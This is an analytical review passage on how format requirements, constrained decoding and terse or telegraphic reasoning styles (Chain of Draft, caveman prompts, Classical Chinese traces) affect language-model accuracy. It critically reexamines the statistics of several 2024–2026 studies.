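In April 2026, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the cost of the request and the cost of the decoder separately. They define the format tax as

$$\text{format tax} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{free-form}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{formatted}}$$

Lee and colleagues had ten models answer questions in free text, then with a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, then with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. Six were open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four were available only through an API. The reasoning tests were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The formats were simple, with a place for the reasoning followed by one for the answer. The researchers used a language model to grade the maths answers, because ordinary extraction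 software missed correct answers inside some of the markup and so made the loss of accuracy from formatting look larger.

For the open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. By McNemar's test, accuracy fell significantly in 72 of 144 comparisons (six models, three benchmarks, four formats, decoder on or off) and rose significantly in 4. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split evenly between rises and falls. Of the 72 losses, 40 were in maths, 26 in logic and 6 in science. There were fewer science questions, so the low count doesn't mean science is immune. Asking for a format without constrained decoding lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by an average of 5.8 points in science and 5.4 in maths.

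The models lost accuracy when asked for a fixed format, and they often failed to produce it. Without constrained decoding, only 55.7% of replies were valid. Constrained decoding raised this to 92.2% but changed accuracy little, from 57.3% to 55.7%.

Many individual answers also changed in ways the averages don't show. About 24% of the answers that were right in free text became wrong after the format request. Free-text accuracy was 61.5%, so this was roughly 15 questions in every 100. The net loss was only about 4, so around 11 others must have gone from wrong to right. Some of these answers would also have changed between two free-text runs.

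Lee and colleagues suspect that fixed formats make the model write out less of its reasoning. Formatted replies were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens, and answers flipped most often where the length had changed most in either direction. Their explanation is plausible, but the lengths weren't set experimentally, so the difficulty of the problems could also explain the pattern.

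A format request can also change answers to questions that need hardly any reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used requests with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree", and compared prose replies with replies in a data format. Average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 bits in prose to 1.58 in the data format. Only six of the 44 models showed a detectable change individually, but all six moved towards the most common answer. This looks more like an association between data formats and conventional answers than a result of the format leaving less room for reasoning.

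Three of the four closed models gained accuracy on average when asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 2.5 each, mostly on logic puzzles. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. But when constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML, its maths score fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. Its score did not collapse with JSON. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the model's structured output mainly on JSON, which would explain the difference.

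### The prose control and the token budget

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in that study, but in June 2026 Fan reported that JSON cost it 36 points on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Fan's schema was much more demanding, with nested fields for each part of the working. The information-matched prose control splits Haiku's loss in two:

$$\underbrace{88.7 - 80.7}_{\text{longer instructions: } 8.0} \;+\; \underbrace{80.7 - 52.5}_{\text{JSON instead of prose: } 28.2} \;=\; 36.2$$

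Most of the 28.2-point loss came from replies being cut off. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Haiku ran out of space in 49% of its JSON replies, and 45 of those 49 were wrong. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens lifted its JSON score to 81.7%, and 8,192 lifted it to 84.0%, with only 2% of replies cut short. That final score is 4.7 points, or about five problems, below the plain prompt's, but above the 80.7% that the prose control scored in the main experiment. Without a prose control at the larger limit, it is unclear whether any of Haiku's remaining loss is specific to JSON.

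GPT-4o-mini's results are the better evidence that a format can interfere with reasoning. The model scored 62.3% with the plain prompt, 53.7% with the prose control and 34.3% in JSON, a loss of 28 points from the plain prompt to JSON. None of its JSON replies hit the token limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its JSON score only from 34% to 36%. Fan attributes the whole loss to competition between JSON and the mathematics, but the longer instructions account for 8.6 of the 28 points.

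Fan then varied the schema while keeping the problems the same. These are average scores, in percent, with the original token limit:

| Requested output | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 86.0 | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| JSON, answer only | 89.7 | 17.0 | 53.7 |
| JSON, one reasoning field | 90.3 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| JSON, structured steps | 86.0 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| JSON, full nested schema | 55.3 | 42.3 | 36.3 |

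A schema with one field for reasoning caused essentially no loss in accuracy, so a few brackets and quotation marks can't be the problem. More elaborate schemas did lower accuracy, but Fan changed the prompt length, the number of fields and the nesting together, so the table doesn't show which of these matters. GPT-4o's 17% with the answer-only schema has a different cause, since that schema had no place for working. Haiku presumably wrote its working outside the JSON, which it was free to do. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply only through a function call, in which the model fills in values for a program, it wrote no working outside those values and scored 10%.

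Claude Opus 4.7 lost much less on Fan's 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON (p = 0.092). On 198 graduate-level science questions it lost 4 points (p = 0.169). Pooling the two gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the results. Adding a third benchmark of 500 very hard problems, where JSON led to 41 losses and 40 gains, raises p to 0.17. Strong models may well lose a few points on hard problems, but there is not enough data here to establish that.

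### Does difficulty explain the null result?

Yuan and colleagues found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. Fan's explanation is that a fixed format hurts performance only when a task is near the limit of a model's ability, and most of these tasks were easy for GPT-4o. Fan's regression over four models and four hard benchmarks offers some support, because models with lower accuracy on other benchmarks lost more accuracy with JSON (p = 0.004).

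The explanation fits some of Yuan and colleagues' tasks. GPT-4o scored at least 94% in free text on grade-school maths, letter concatenation and tracking shuffled objects, which left little room for the format to matter. But it scored only 69% on judging whether statements about credit applicants were factual, and no format lowered that score by more than half a point, although this was one of the largest tests, with 1,782 examples. The clearest loss was on shuffled objects, from 99.2% to 96.5% in JSON (p = 0.030), which is the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty explained the losses. This loss may be chance, since two of the 24 format comparisons had p-values below 0.05 and the other was a gain.

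The difference in schemas explains the conflict better. Yuan and colleagues asked for two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored 58.7% on hard maths with a similarly simple schema, 56.3% in free text and 42.3% with the full nested schema. GPT-4o therefore handled hard problems in JSON at least as well as in free text when the schema was simple. Difficulty may still matter, but mainly when the schema itself adds work.

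That doesn't explain why the open-weight models in *The Format Tax* lost accuracy with equally simple formats. The most likely difference is their training. Yuan and colleagues also found that small models were more sensitive.Varying the format or prompt had an effect in 7 of 24 scenarios, and the models sometimes produced the format successfully less than half the time. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but often hurt instruction-tuned models on generation tasks. Further training can help. *GrammarRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to adapt models to particular grammars and raised their scores under constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points.

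Most of Yuan and colleagues' tests had between 40 and 200 questions, so they would often miss a loss of 4 points, the average drop caused by a format request in the open-weight models. Their result rules out large effects of a light schema on GPT-4o for most of these tasks, but small effects are still possible, and the result doesn't show what a heavy schema would do.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

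If the trouble comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, doing them one after the other should help. In 2024, Tam and colleagues had models answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer into the required format. Most models scored almost the same as in free text, though Llama-3-8B sometimes made mistakes in the conversion.

Lee and colleagues compared a single formatted reply with a free-text answer that a second call reformatted. The second method was significantly better in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. That gain is larger than the format tax, so avoiding the tax can't explain all of it. On the science questions, five of the six open-weight models scored higher after reformatting than in free text, by up to 8 points. Changing the format of a wrong answer doesn't correct it, so the second call must have given the models another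 chance at the problem or made their answers easier to score.

Hidden reasoning before the reply worked about as well and needed only one call. Scores rose in 43 of the 72 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, and fell in 11. Part of this gain comes from the extra reasoning and is unrelated to format. A fairer comparison is with free-text replies that also followed hidden reasoning. Against those, no model lost more than 3 points on average on any benchmark. Fan saw a similar pattern with Opus 4.7, whose JSON score on AIME rose from 91.0% to 94.7% with extended thinking.

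Fan also tested delayed formatting in a single prompt, which told the model to think in ordinary language and then write JSON. The recovery rate is the share of the lost accuracy that this restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{delayed} - \text{simultaneous}}{\text{free text} - \text{simultaneous}}$$

For GPT-4o-mini this is (56.7 − 37.4) / (59.6 − 37.4), or 87%. For Haiku it is about 80%, since its score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text. GPT-4o scored 58.3%, higher than its 53.0% in free text. These rates probably overstate the benefit of the delay. The delayed prompt was only 522 characters long, so it can't have contained the full instructions of the much longer JSON prompt, and in Fan's other results a lighter schema removed most of the loss without any delay. For Haiku, a larger token limit alone also recovered most of the loss.

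A decoder can switch from free text to a fixed format automatically. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then turn on constrained decoding for the rest of the reply. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, use the same idea and give a theoretical argument for it.

The argument starts from the fact that a transformer, the standard design for language models, does a fixed number of layers of computation per token. If a grammar accepts only "yes" or "no", the model has one token's worth of computation to find the answer. Earlier results imply that it can then solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links is probably outside this class. If the model can write intermediate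 steps, it has more computation available, and a suitably built transformer can simulate any ordinary computer program by writing out one step per token. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the grammar $G$ to

$$G_a \rightarrow R\,G$$

where $R$ covers the reasoning and $G$ still governs the final answer.

In practice, CRANE lets the model reason without constraints until it writes an opening marker, which is `<<` in the maths experiments. The decoder then applies the grammar only until the closing marker, `>>`, so the model can write several formal expressions with free text between them. The prompt has to explain how to use the markers, usually with examples. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't provide.

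The maths experiments, which used word problems whose answers are formulas, are unusually good at separating the effect of masking from the effect of losing the working. When nine models answered without working, constrained decoding changed their accuracy by −1 to +5 points, so the mask did almost no harm. CRANE scored 3 to 18 points higher than constrained decoding, mostly because its replies had room for working. They averaged 131 to 269 tokens, compared with 17 to 36 for constrained decoding. CRANE also beat reasoning without a grammar by 2 to 10 points, at least partly by preventing syntax errors. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised the share of valid formulas from 82% to 94% and accuracy from 29% to 38%.

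In a second task, models translated 203 English arguments into formal logic. The ordinary grammar already allowed reasoning inside comments, and constrained decoding beat free text for all three models, by 0.5 to 9.4 points. So a grammar can improve accuracy when it leaves room for reasoning and the answer is itself code. The theorem covers only grammars with a finite number of valid replies. A JSON schema with a free-text reasoning field allows reasoning of any length, so the theorem can't explain why GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy with Fan's nested schema.

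### The wording of the answer slot

The way a prompt asks for the answer can matter even when everything before the request stays the same. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (May 2026), Ding and Zhang tested models on short stories whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on stories that agree with common sense. On 80 stories that contradict it, the probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time for every model. The models' own "Yes" or "No" answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

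Ding and Zhang then changed only the answer slot. When Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether one thing caused the other, it was right on 21 of 80 stories (26.3%). When it had to choose between two labelled options, one with an arrow from the first thing to the second and one with the arrow reversed, it was right on 79 (98.8%). The first score is well below chance for a yes-or-no question, which suggests that common sense was biasing the model towards the wrong word.

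The slots aren't quite equivalent, however, because the arrows imply that one of two directions is correct, while the yes-or-no version requires the model to accept or reject a claim. Ding and Zhang also acknowledge that the label the probe learned is partly mixed up with the question format. Changing the activations along the probe's direction hardly affected the answers the model gave. Copying in the whole internal state from a matching common-sense story corrected 57% of the 42 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong, so the relevant information seems to extend beyond what the probe detects.

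Letting the model reason before it answered closed much of the gap. In one test, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of "Yes" answers from 11% to 79%, while rewording the slot as a free-form question barely helped. For these stories, a one-word answer is therefore a poor measure of what the model can work out, as GPT-4o's 17% was with Fan's answer-only schema.

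## Reasoning in terse or telegraphic language

Asking a model to write its reasoning in fewer words saves tokens and is less drastic than requiring a one-word answer, which leaves no room for written reasoning. Terse styles have become popular because users pay for each token and wait while the model writes it, and researchers have measured how much these styles reduce accuracy.

### One problem in three styles

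The benchmark GSM8K includes a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much she earns a day.

| Style | Working |
|---|---|
| Full sentences | The ducks lay 16 eggs, and Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 of them herself. That leaves 16 − 7 = 9 to sell. At $2 per egg, she earns 9 × 2 = $18 a day. |
| Chain of Draft | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 |
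| Caveman | Eggs 16. Eat 3, bake 4. Left 9. Sell 9 × 2 = 18. |

"Caveman" is the popular name for a style without articles, prepositions and other function words. The version here adapts one from the project page of *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), a study of terse prompts and replies. All three solutions reach 18 by the same arithmetic, but the Chain of Draft line has no label showing what the 9 counts. This does no harm here, but the model might need the label later in a longer problem.

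The shorthand in the middle row comes from *Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which told models to think step by step in at most five words per step. It gave them handwritten examples but did not enforce the limit. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 95.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 91.1% with Chain of Draft and 53.3% with no written reasoning. Chain of Draft averaged 44 tokens, compared with 205 for ordinary reasoning, so it kept most of the accuracy gain at about a fifth of the length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored about 4 points lower with Chain of Draft than with ordinary reasoning.

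The paper's headline figure, that Chain of Draft can use as little as 7.6% of the tokens, comes from Sonnet's answers to questions about sports. Sonnet wrote 14 tokens instead of 189, and its score rose from 93.2% to 97.3%. But these questions are a weak test of compressed reasoning, because Sonnet scored 90.6% on them without writing out any reasoning.

Without the handwritten examples, Chain of Draft worked much less well. Sonnet scored 65.5% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% with ordinary reasoning and 61.9% with no working. A shortage of tokens can't explain the low score, because Sonnet wrote 74 tokens per problem, nearly twice as many as when it had examples and scored 91.4%. Xu and colleagues suspect the cause is that training data contains little reasoning in this style. They give the same explanation for the large losses in small models, such as Llama-3.2-3B's fall from 70.7% to 52.5%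 even with examples. They suggest fine-tuning on terse reasoning as a remedy but did not try it.

### Does accuracy depend only on length?

In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tested whether different terse styles of reasoning give the same accuracy at the same length. They used 31 prompts on three sets of 500 maths problems. Some prompts limited the number of words, tokens or steps, while others asked for a style, such as bullet points, Chinese or "Do not use proper grammar". When they plotted accuracy against average length, most of the prompts fell close to a single curve, and they concluded that the length of the reasoning matters far more than how it is written.

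These are some of their results on maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each cell gives the percent accuracy and the average number of output tokens.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 80.8 / 585 | 75.0 / 506 | 80.8 / 324 | 74.4 / 551 |
| Be concise | 80.4 / 415 | 74.8 / 418 | 78.2 / 227 | 76.6 / 442 |
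| No proper grammar | 78.8 / 189 | 61.0 / 119 | 76.8 / 172 | 68.4 / 217 |
| Bullet points only | 75.0 / 185 | 63.0 / 128 | 75.8 / 167 | 70.0 / 193 |
| Numbers or equations only | 79.4 / 221 | 68.8 / 189 | 76.6 / 130 | 63.4 / 304 |
| Abbreviate words | 74.2 / 275 | 56.6 / 259 | 77.2 / 220 | 70.2 / 327 |
| Final answer only | 41.8 / 9 | 32.4 / 6 | 48.2 / 7 | 42.6 / 20 |

Bad grammar did little harm to the stronger models. GPT-4o's score fell by 2 points, but it used two thirds fewer tokens. The single curve describes Sonnet's results well, since the four most compressed styles all scored within 1.4 points of each other.

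The curve relating length to accuracy fits GPT-4o-mini poorly. On 500 questions, the model wrote 259 tokens and scored 56.6% with abbreviated words, but wrote 189 tokens and scored 68.8% with numbers and equations only. Abbreviating words doesn't necessarily save tokens, and abbreviations may also be harder for a small model to use. Llama 3.3 did worst with numbers and equations only, although it wrote more that way than with bullet points. Lee, Che and Peng acknowledge that weaker models and harder problems fit the curve less well. Length therefore explains most of the gap between no working and long working, but style still matters for some models.

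They also proposed that each question has a "token complexity", the minimum number of tokens a given model needs to solve it. If $t_{i,k}$ is the length of the reply to question $i$ under prompt $k$, the hypothesis is

$$\text{correct}_{i,k} = \mathbf{1}\{t_{i,k} \ge \tau_i\}$$

where $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that question. On one competition problem, Sonnet got nearly every reply above 53 tokens right and every shorter one wrong, with two exceptions among the 31 prompts. Across all questions, the fitted thresholds classified 90% to 97% of replies correctly.

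That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose each threshold to fit the same 31 replies. A threshold can also be shorter than every reply, in which case it always predicts success. If a model solves a question with 28 of the 31 prompts, such a threshold is right 28 times even if length doesn't matter. The hypothesis also implies that extra tokens never reduce accuracy, which conflicts with Marjanović and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate when it reasoned for too long.

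If the thresholds are roughly right, though, choosing the length for each question would save many more tokens than any fixed style. GPT-4o used an average of 266 tokens per GSM8K problem, and "Be concise" cut this to 190. Writing only the minimum for each solvable problem would take an average of 24. No known method gets close to that average without a way to check the answers. When GPT-4o first had to estimate how many tokens a problem needed, it did slightly worse than with the bad-grammar prompt and used more tokens.

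Average length can't show whether terse reasoning makes better use of each token, because a terse model might just stop sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, distinguished these possibilities by interrupting Qwen3-14B while it reasoned. They gave it 500 MMLU-Pro questions, with and without an instruction to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer, and ran each version eight times. After 512 tokens, they closed any unfinished reasoning trace and took the answer letter with the highest probability.

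The instruction raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5% (95% interval for the gain, 2.1 to 5.6 points). Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, as the share of runs that had finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But the concise run also did better by 2.7 points (0.6 to 5.0) among pairs in which neither run had finished, so its first 512 tokens were more useful, on average, than those of ordinary reasoning. This may be because the wording was more compact, or because the request for an early answer led the model to settle on a candidate sooner. At 2,048 tokens the gain was 1.0 point, with an interval that included zero. Another prompt, which asked for concision and announced a token limit, shortened traces by 12% to 17% but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same length.

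### Shortening the question and shortening the reply

*CAVEWOMAN* compares two ways of saving tokens that advice about caveman style often mixes together. Adeyemi and colleagues either removed words from the question before the model saw it, or left the question intact and told the model to reply in the reduced style. They used five levels:

- Level 0 has full sentences.
- Level 1, called telegraphic, drops articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words.
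- Level 2 keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers.
- Level 3 keeps only nouns and numbers.
- Level 4 allows 15 tokens.

They tested eight models on 11,465 questions from five datasets: GSM8K, two sets of science questions, one of commonsense questions and one of yes-or-no questions about a passage. These are some of the GSM8K scores, in percent:

| Model and what was shortened | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
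|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question | 89.8 | 74.4 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o, reply | 91.5 | 95.6 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.4, question | 90.8 | 82.8 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.4, reply | 96.9 | 96.3 | 96.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, question | 77.4 | 46.8 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reply | 82.4 | 72.3 | 46.9 |

Shortening the question did much more harm than shortening the reply because the filter deletes words whether or not the problem needs them. At level 2 it removes "how much" from the duck problem, so the model has to guess what to calculate. A model that shortens its own reply has read the whole question and can keep whatever it needs. The larger models shortened their replies with almost no loss, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 10 points at level 1 and 35 at level 2. As with Chain of Draft, terse reasoning was harder for a small model. GPT-5.4 is a less direct test because it also reasons in hidden text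 that the instruction did not shorten.

At level 4, which left room for little more than the answer, GPT-4o fell to 57.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 38.5%. Both had scored above 93% when limited to nouns, verbs and numbers. These models needed to write out the intermediate results in an arithmetic solution but could omit most of the grammar.

Shortening questions into telegraphic language raised the average cost per question by 3% to 15% for three of the four commercial models and lowered it by 2.6% for GPT-4o. The telegraphic filter removed about 15 tokens per question, but those three models wrote 10 to 18 more tokens in reply, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. Telegraphic replies made GPT-4o and the two Claude models 1.4 to 2.4 times cheaper. They saved nothing on most datasets for GPT-5.4, because OpenAI charges for the model's hidden reasoning.

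Savings are smaller when a model works as a coding agent, probably because much of an agent's output is code and commands, which have to stay in their normal form. A widely shared "Caveman" add-on advertises a 65% reduction in output tokens. JetBrains measured a saving of only 8.5% on agent tasks, even with the add-on forced on, in *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026). Cavaglione (2026) found a 14% saving with Claude Haiku 4.5 in *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, but the caveman prompt used more tokens than the ordinary one in about a third of cases.

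Terse text already in the context may also make later reasoning shorter. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) rewrote the earlier reasoning from ten DeepSeek runs in different styles and had the model continue three times from each version. Compared with a clean baseline, later reasoning was 24.5% shorter after relaxed prose and 37.4% shorter after extremely telegraphic notes. Every continuation succeeded, so the tasks were too easy to reveal a loss of accuracy. The rewrites also varied in length and wording together, so their effects can't be separated, and only 6 of the 30 sets of continuations became steadily shorter from one style to the next.

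### Correct replies that no longer match

Adeyemi and colleagues also checked whether a terse reply meant the same as the model's full-sentence reply to the same question. They used a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, and counted two replies as matching only if each followed from the other. Across the six models the researchers class as non-reasoning, 51.9% of all level 1 replies were correct but did not match the full-sentence reply. That percentage is of all replies, including wrong ones, so the share among correct replies was higher.

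This result mostly reflects text missing from the terse replies. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to decide whether a Harry Potter attraction was a roller coaster. It cited the passage as evidence in its full reply but answered only "Yes" in its telegraphic one. "Yes" contains no reasoning, so it can't entail the claims in the full reply. The omission is a loss for anyone who reads the replies to check the model's work, but it isn't evidence that terse models reach the right answer by different reasoning.

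The researchers argue that length is not the explanation, because the rate rose to 80.4% when they cut each full reply to the length of the terse one. But a step-by-step reply usually ends with its conclusion, so cutting it short removes the part most likely to match. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, the rate rose from 18.3% to 92.0% after the cut, as one would expect if the remaining text was often an unfinished calculation. The study lacks a better control, which would compare two complete replies of similar length, both in full sentences, to show how often ordinary rewording fails the test. When the researchers checked only whether each reply supported the correct answer, just 11.4% of replies were correct and failed.

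Terse replies sometimes appeared more accurate because the grading software could find an answer in more of them. On science and maths questions from MMLU, Gemma-4-E4B's score rose from 36.5% with full sentences to 71.9% with telegraphic replies. The software found an answer in 49.2% of the full-sentence replies and 87.9% of the telegraphic ones, and it marked the rest wrong. If the replies it couldn't read were correct as often as those it could, easier extraction accounts for about 29 points of the 35-point gain. Many of the full-sentence replies may have reached the 400-token limit before the final answer line.

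Adeyemi and colleagues therefore don't count a gain as better reasoning unless the software could read at least 95% of the full replies. GPT-4o's gain of 4.1 points on GSM8K meets this rule, but unreadable replies among the remaining 5% could still account for the whole gain. The same problem affects the tests of shortened questions, whose system prompt did not ask for a final answer line. Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.0% on the fully worded commonsense questions because the software found an answer in only 3.7% of its replies.

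### A 26-point gain on selected problems

Hakim (2026) described a much larger benefit from brevity in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from the same five benchmarks and selected the 115 problems (7.7%) on which small models had done better than large ones. On this subset, Hakim reported that brief replies raised the accuracy of large models by 26.3 points.

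On those 115 problems, Hakim tested four large models and three small ones with an ordinary prompt and with one that set a word limit, such as 50 words for maths. With the limit, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim argues that verbosity must have lowered the large models' accuracy, since brevity helped only the models that had been overexplaining.

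The selection alone could produce the same pattern. Some of the large models' failures and the small models' successes will have been accidents of the original wording, so any new prompt would reverse a few of each. Hakim used deterministic decoding, which removes random variation between runs but not sensitivity to wording. A reworded prompt with no length limit would have shown how much of the 26.3 points came from brevity. Easier answer extraction could also have contributed, as it did on these benchmarks in *CAVEWOMAN*.

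If the gain is entirely real and brevity makes no difference to the other 1,370 problems, it is worth about 2 points overall:

$$26.3 \times \frac{115}{1485} \approx 2.0$$

Brevity might also lower scores on those other problems, which this experiment did not test. The claim that brevity "reverses" the ranking of large and small models rests on even less data, from two benchmarks with 13 and 11 selected problems. On the 34 selected reading-comprehension problems, the gap between large and small models stayed about the same. Hakim describes the two-thirds reduction in the average gap as an upper bound, partly because the four large models were chosen for their strong tendency to overthink.

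*CAVEWOMAN* has no such selection, and its results look quite different. On the four benchmarks where the software could reliably read Sonnet 4.6's full replies, telegraphic replies changed its accuracy by less than 1 point. Brevity did not generally improve accuracy, though these averages could mask large gains on a few problems.

### Classical Chinese and compact modern Chinese

These studies change the length and style of the reasoning together. Li and Zhou's Classical Chinese experiment comes closest to testing register itself, because its control, the model trained on compact modern-Chinese rewrites, is also terse. For the Classical Chinese version, Li and Zhou instructed Qwen3.5-397B to keep every key step, comparison and calculation in order, leave numbers and formulas unchanged, and delete filler and repeated checks that added nothing. The median trace shrank from 926 characters to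 382.

The instructions for the control were similar but banned classical expressions, and Li and Zhou used the same training settings for both models. These are the scores on the 588 exam questions, in percent, by token budget:

| Model | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 6,144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, verbose | 11.4 | 32.3 | 50.9 | 58.8 |
| Original, told to be concise | 13.4 | 32.0 | 44.9 | 47.5 |
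| Trained on long modern Chinese | 37.1 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 53.7 |
| Trained on compact modern Chinese | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 53.4 |
| Trained on Classical Chinese | 52.9 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 55.6 |

Classical Chinese beats the compact control by 0.7, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.2 points. With 588 questions and accuracy near 53%, the standard error of a single score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{588}} \approx 0.021$$

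or about 2 points, so each lead is about the size of the uncertainty in one score or smaller. The four budgets are also not four independent tests. Both models usually finished in fewer than 500 tokens, and decoding was deterministic, so most replies were the same at every budget above the smallest.

Because both models answered the same questions, a paired test is more appropriate. At 6,144 tokens the lead is 13 questions. By McNemar's original approximation, that is significant at the 5% level only if one model was right and the other wrong on at most 44 questions. The scores for individual subjects imply at least 29 such questions. For example, the Classical Chinese model got five more law questions right and five fewer psychology questions. This minimum omits gains and losses that cancel out within a subject, so the full count is probably above 44, in which case the lead is not significant.

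The Classical Chinese model also led the control on two other sets of Chinese exam questions, by 0.8 to 2.0 points on C-Eval and by 1.0 to 2.1 points on AGIEval. This makes it more likely that the Classical Chinese model really is slightly better, but it doesn't establish that register is the reason. All three tests compare the same two trained models, and another training run might come out differently.

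The traces also differed in length and content. At a budget of 1,024 tokens, the Classical Chinese model wrote 394 tokens on average and the control wrote 255. At 6,144, the averages were 468 and 274. The Classical Chinese traces were therefore 55% to 71% longer, although the register is supposed to be more compact. On a physics question about escape velocity, both models derived the right formula. The control stopped when it found the matching option, while the Classical Chinese model went on to reject eight of the other nine. Extra checks like these could raise accuracy slightly in any register.

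Other versions of the training data make an effect of register harder to see. When the same rewriting model was instructed to make the Classical Chinese as short as possible, the trained model scored 49.3% to 51.2%, below the modern-Chinese control at every budget. Training on Classical Chinese rewrites by another model, MiniMax-M2.7, gave similar scores, while training on rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 53.7% to 55.1%. At the smallest budget, scores for the Classical Chinese versions ranged from 47.4% to 53.7%. The choice of rewriter and instructions therefore changed scores by more than the 0.7 points that separated the two registers.

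Telling the original model to be concise lowered its score by 11 points at the largest budget and hardly helped at the smallest. But training on compact traces gave much better results at 1,024 tokens, which fits Xu and colleagues' suggestion that models need practice with terse reasoning.

With a 6,144-token budget, the original verbose model scored 58.8% and the Classical Chinese model 55.6%, but the original model wrote about seven times as much text and still left 14.3% of questions unanswered. Retraining may account for some of the gap, because the model trained on long modern Chinese scored only 53.7%. The effect of brevity is clearer in maths. With the largest budget, the model trained on long traces solved 56 of the 68 questions, compared with 49 for Classical Chinese and 48 for compact modern Chinese, so the loss was about the same in either register.

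## Which parts of a reasoning trace improve the answer

Li and Zhou's Classical Chinese experiment didn't fully separate wording from content, and other researchers have tried more direct methods. They have rewritten traces without changing the steps, padded them with irrelevant text, banned particular words, and trained models on reworded or meaningless traces.

The most obvious way a trace could help is by recording facts and intermediate results that the model can use when it writes the answer. If nothing else matters, two traces with the same steps should work equally well in any wording. The extra computation that comes with each token could also matter, in which case even meaningless text might help. A familiar style might help too, if a trace that reads like a good solution makes good next steps more likely.

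### Short and long traces with the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, used traces that models wrote on their own. They had each of 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired short traces with ones that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers in both traces masked. Matching the plans matters because models write more when they struggle. Across all of Qwen3-4B's samples, longer traces tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.25), but this pattern nearly disappeared among traces with the same plan.

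These are the differences in accuracy on 500 competition maths problems, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A positive number means the longer traces did better. Wang and Reid repeated the matching with a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8.

| Models | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
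| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

For most reasoning models, writing traces at least 50% longer did not help. The exceptions are the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's traces. Models that other groups built from the same base and teacher gained nothing, so Wang and Reid treat the gain as specific to DeepSeek's weights. For models without reasoning training, the result depends on the judge and the benchmark. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B was 7.9 points more accurate with its longer traces.

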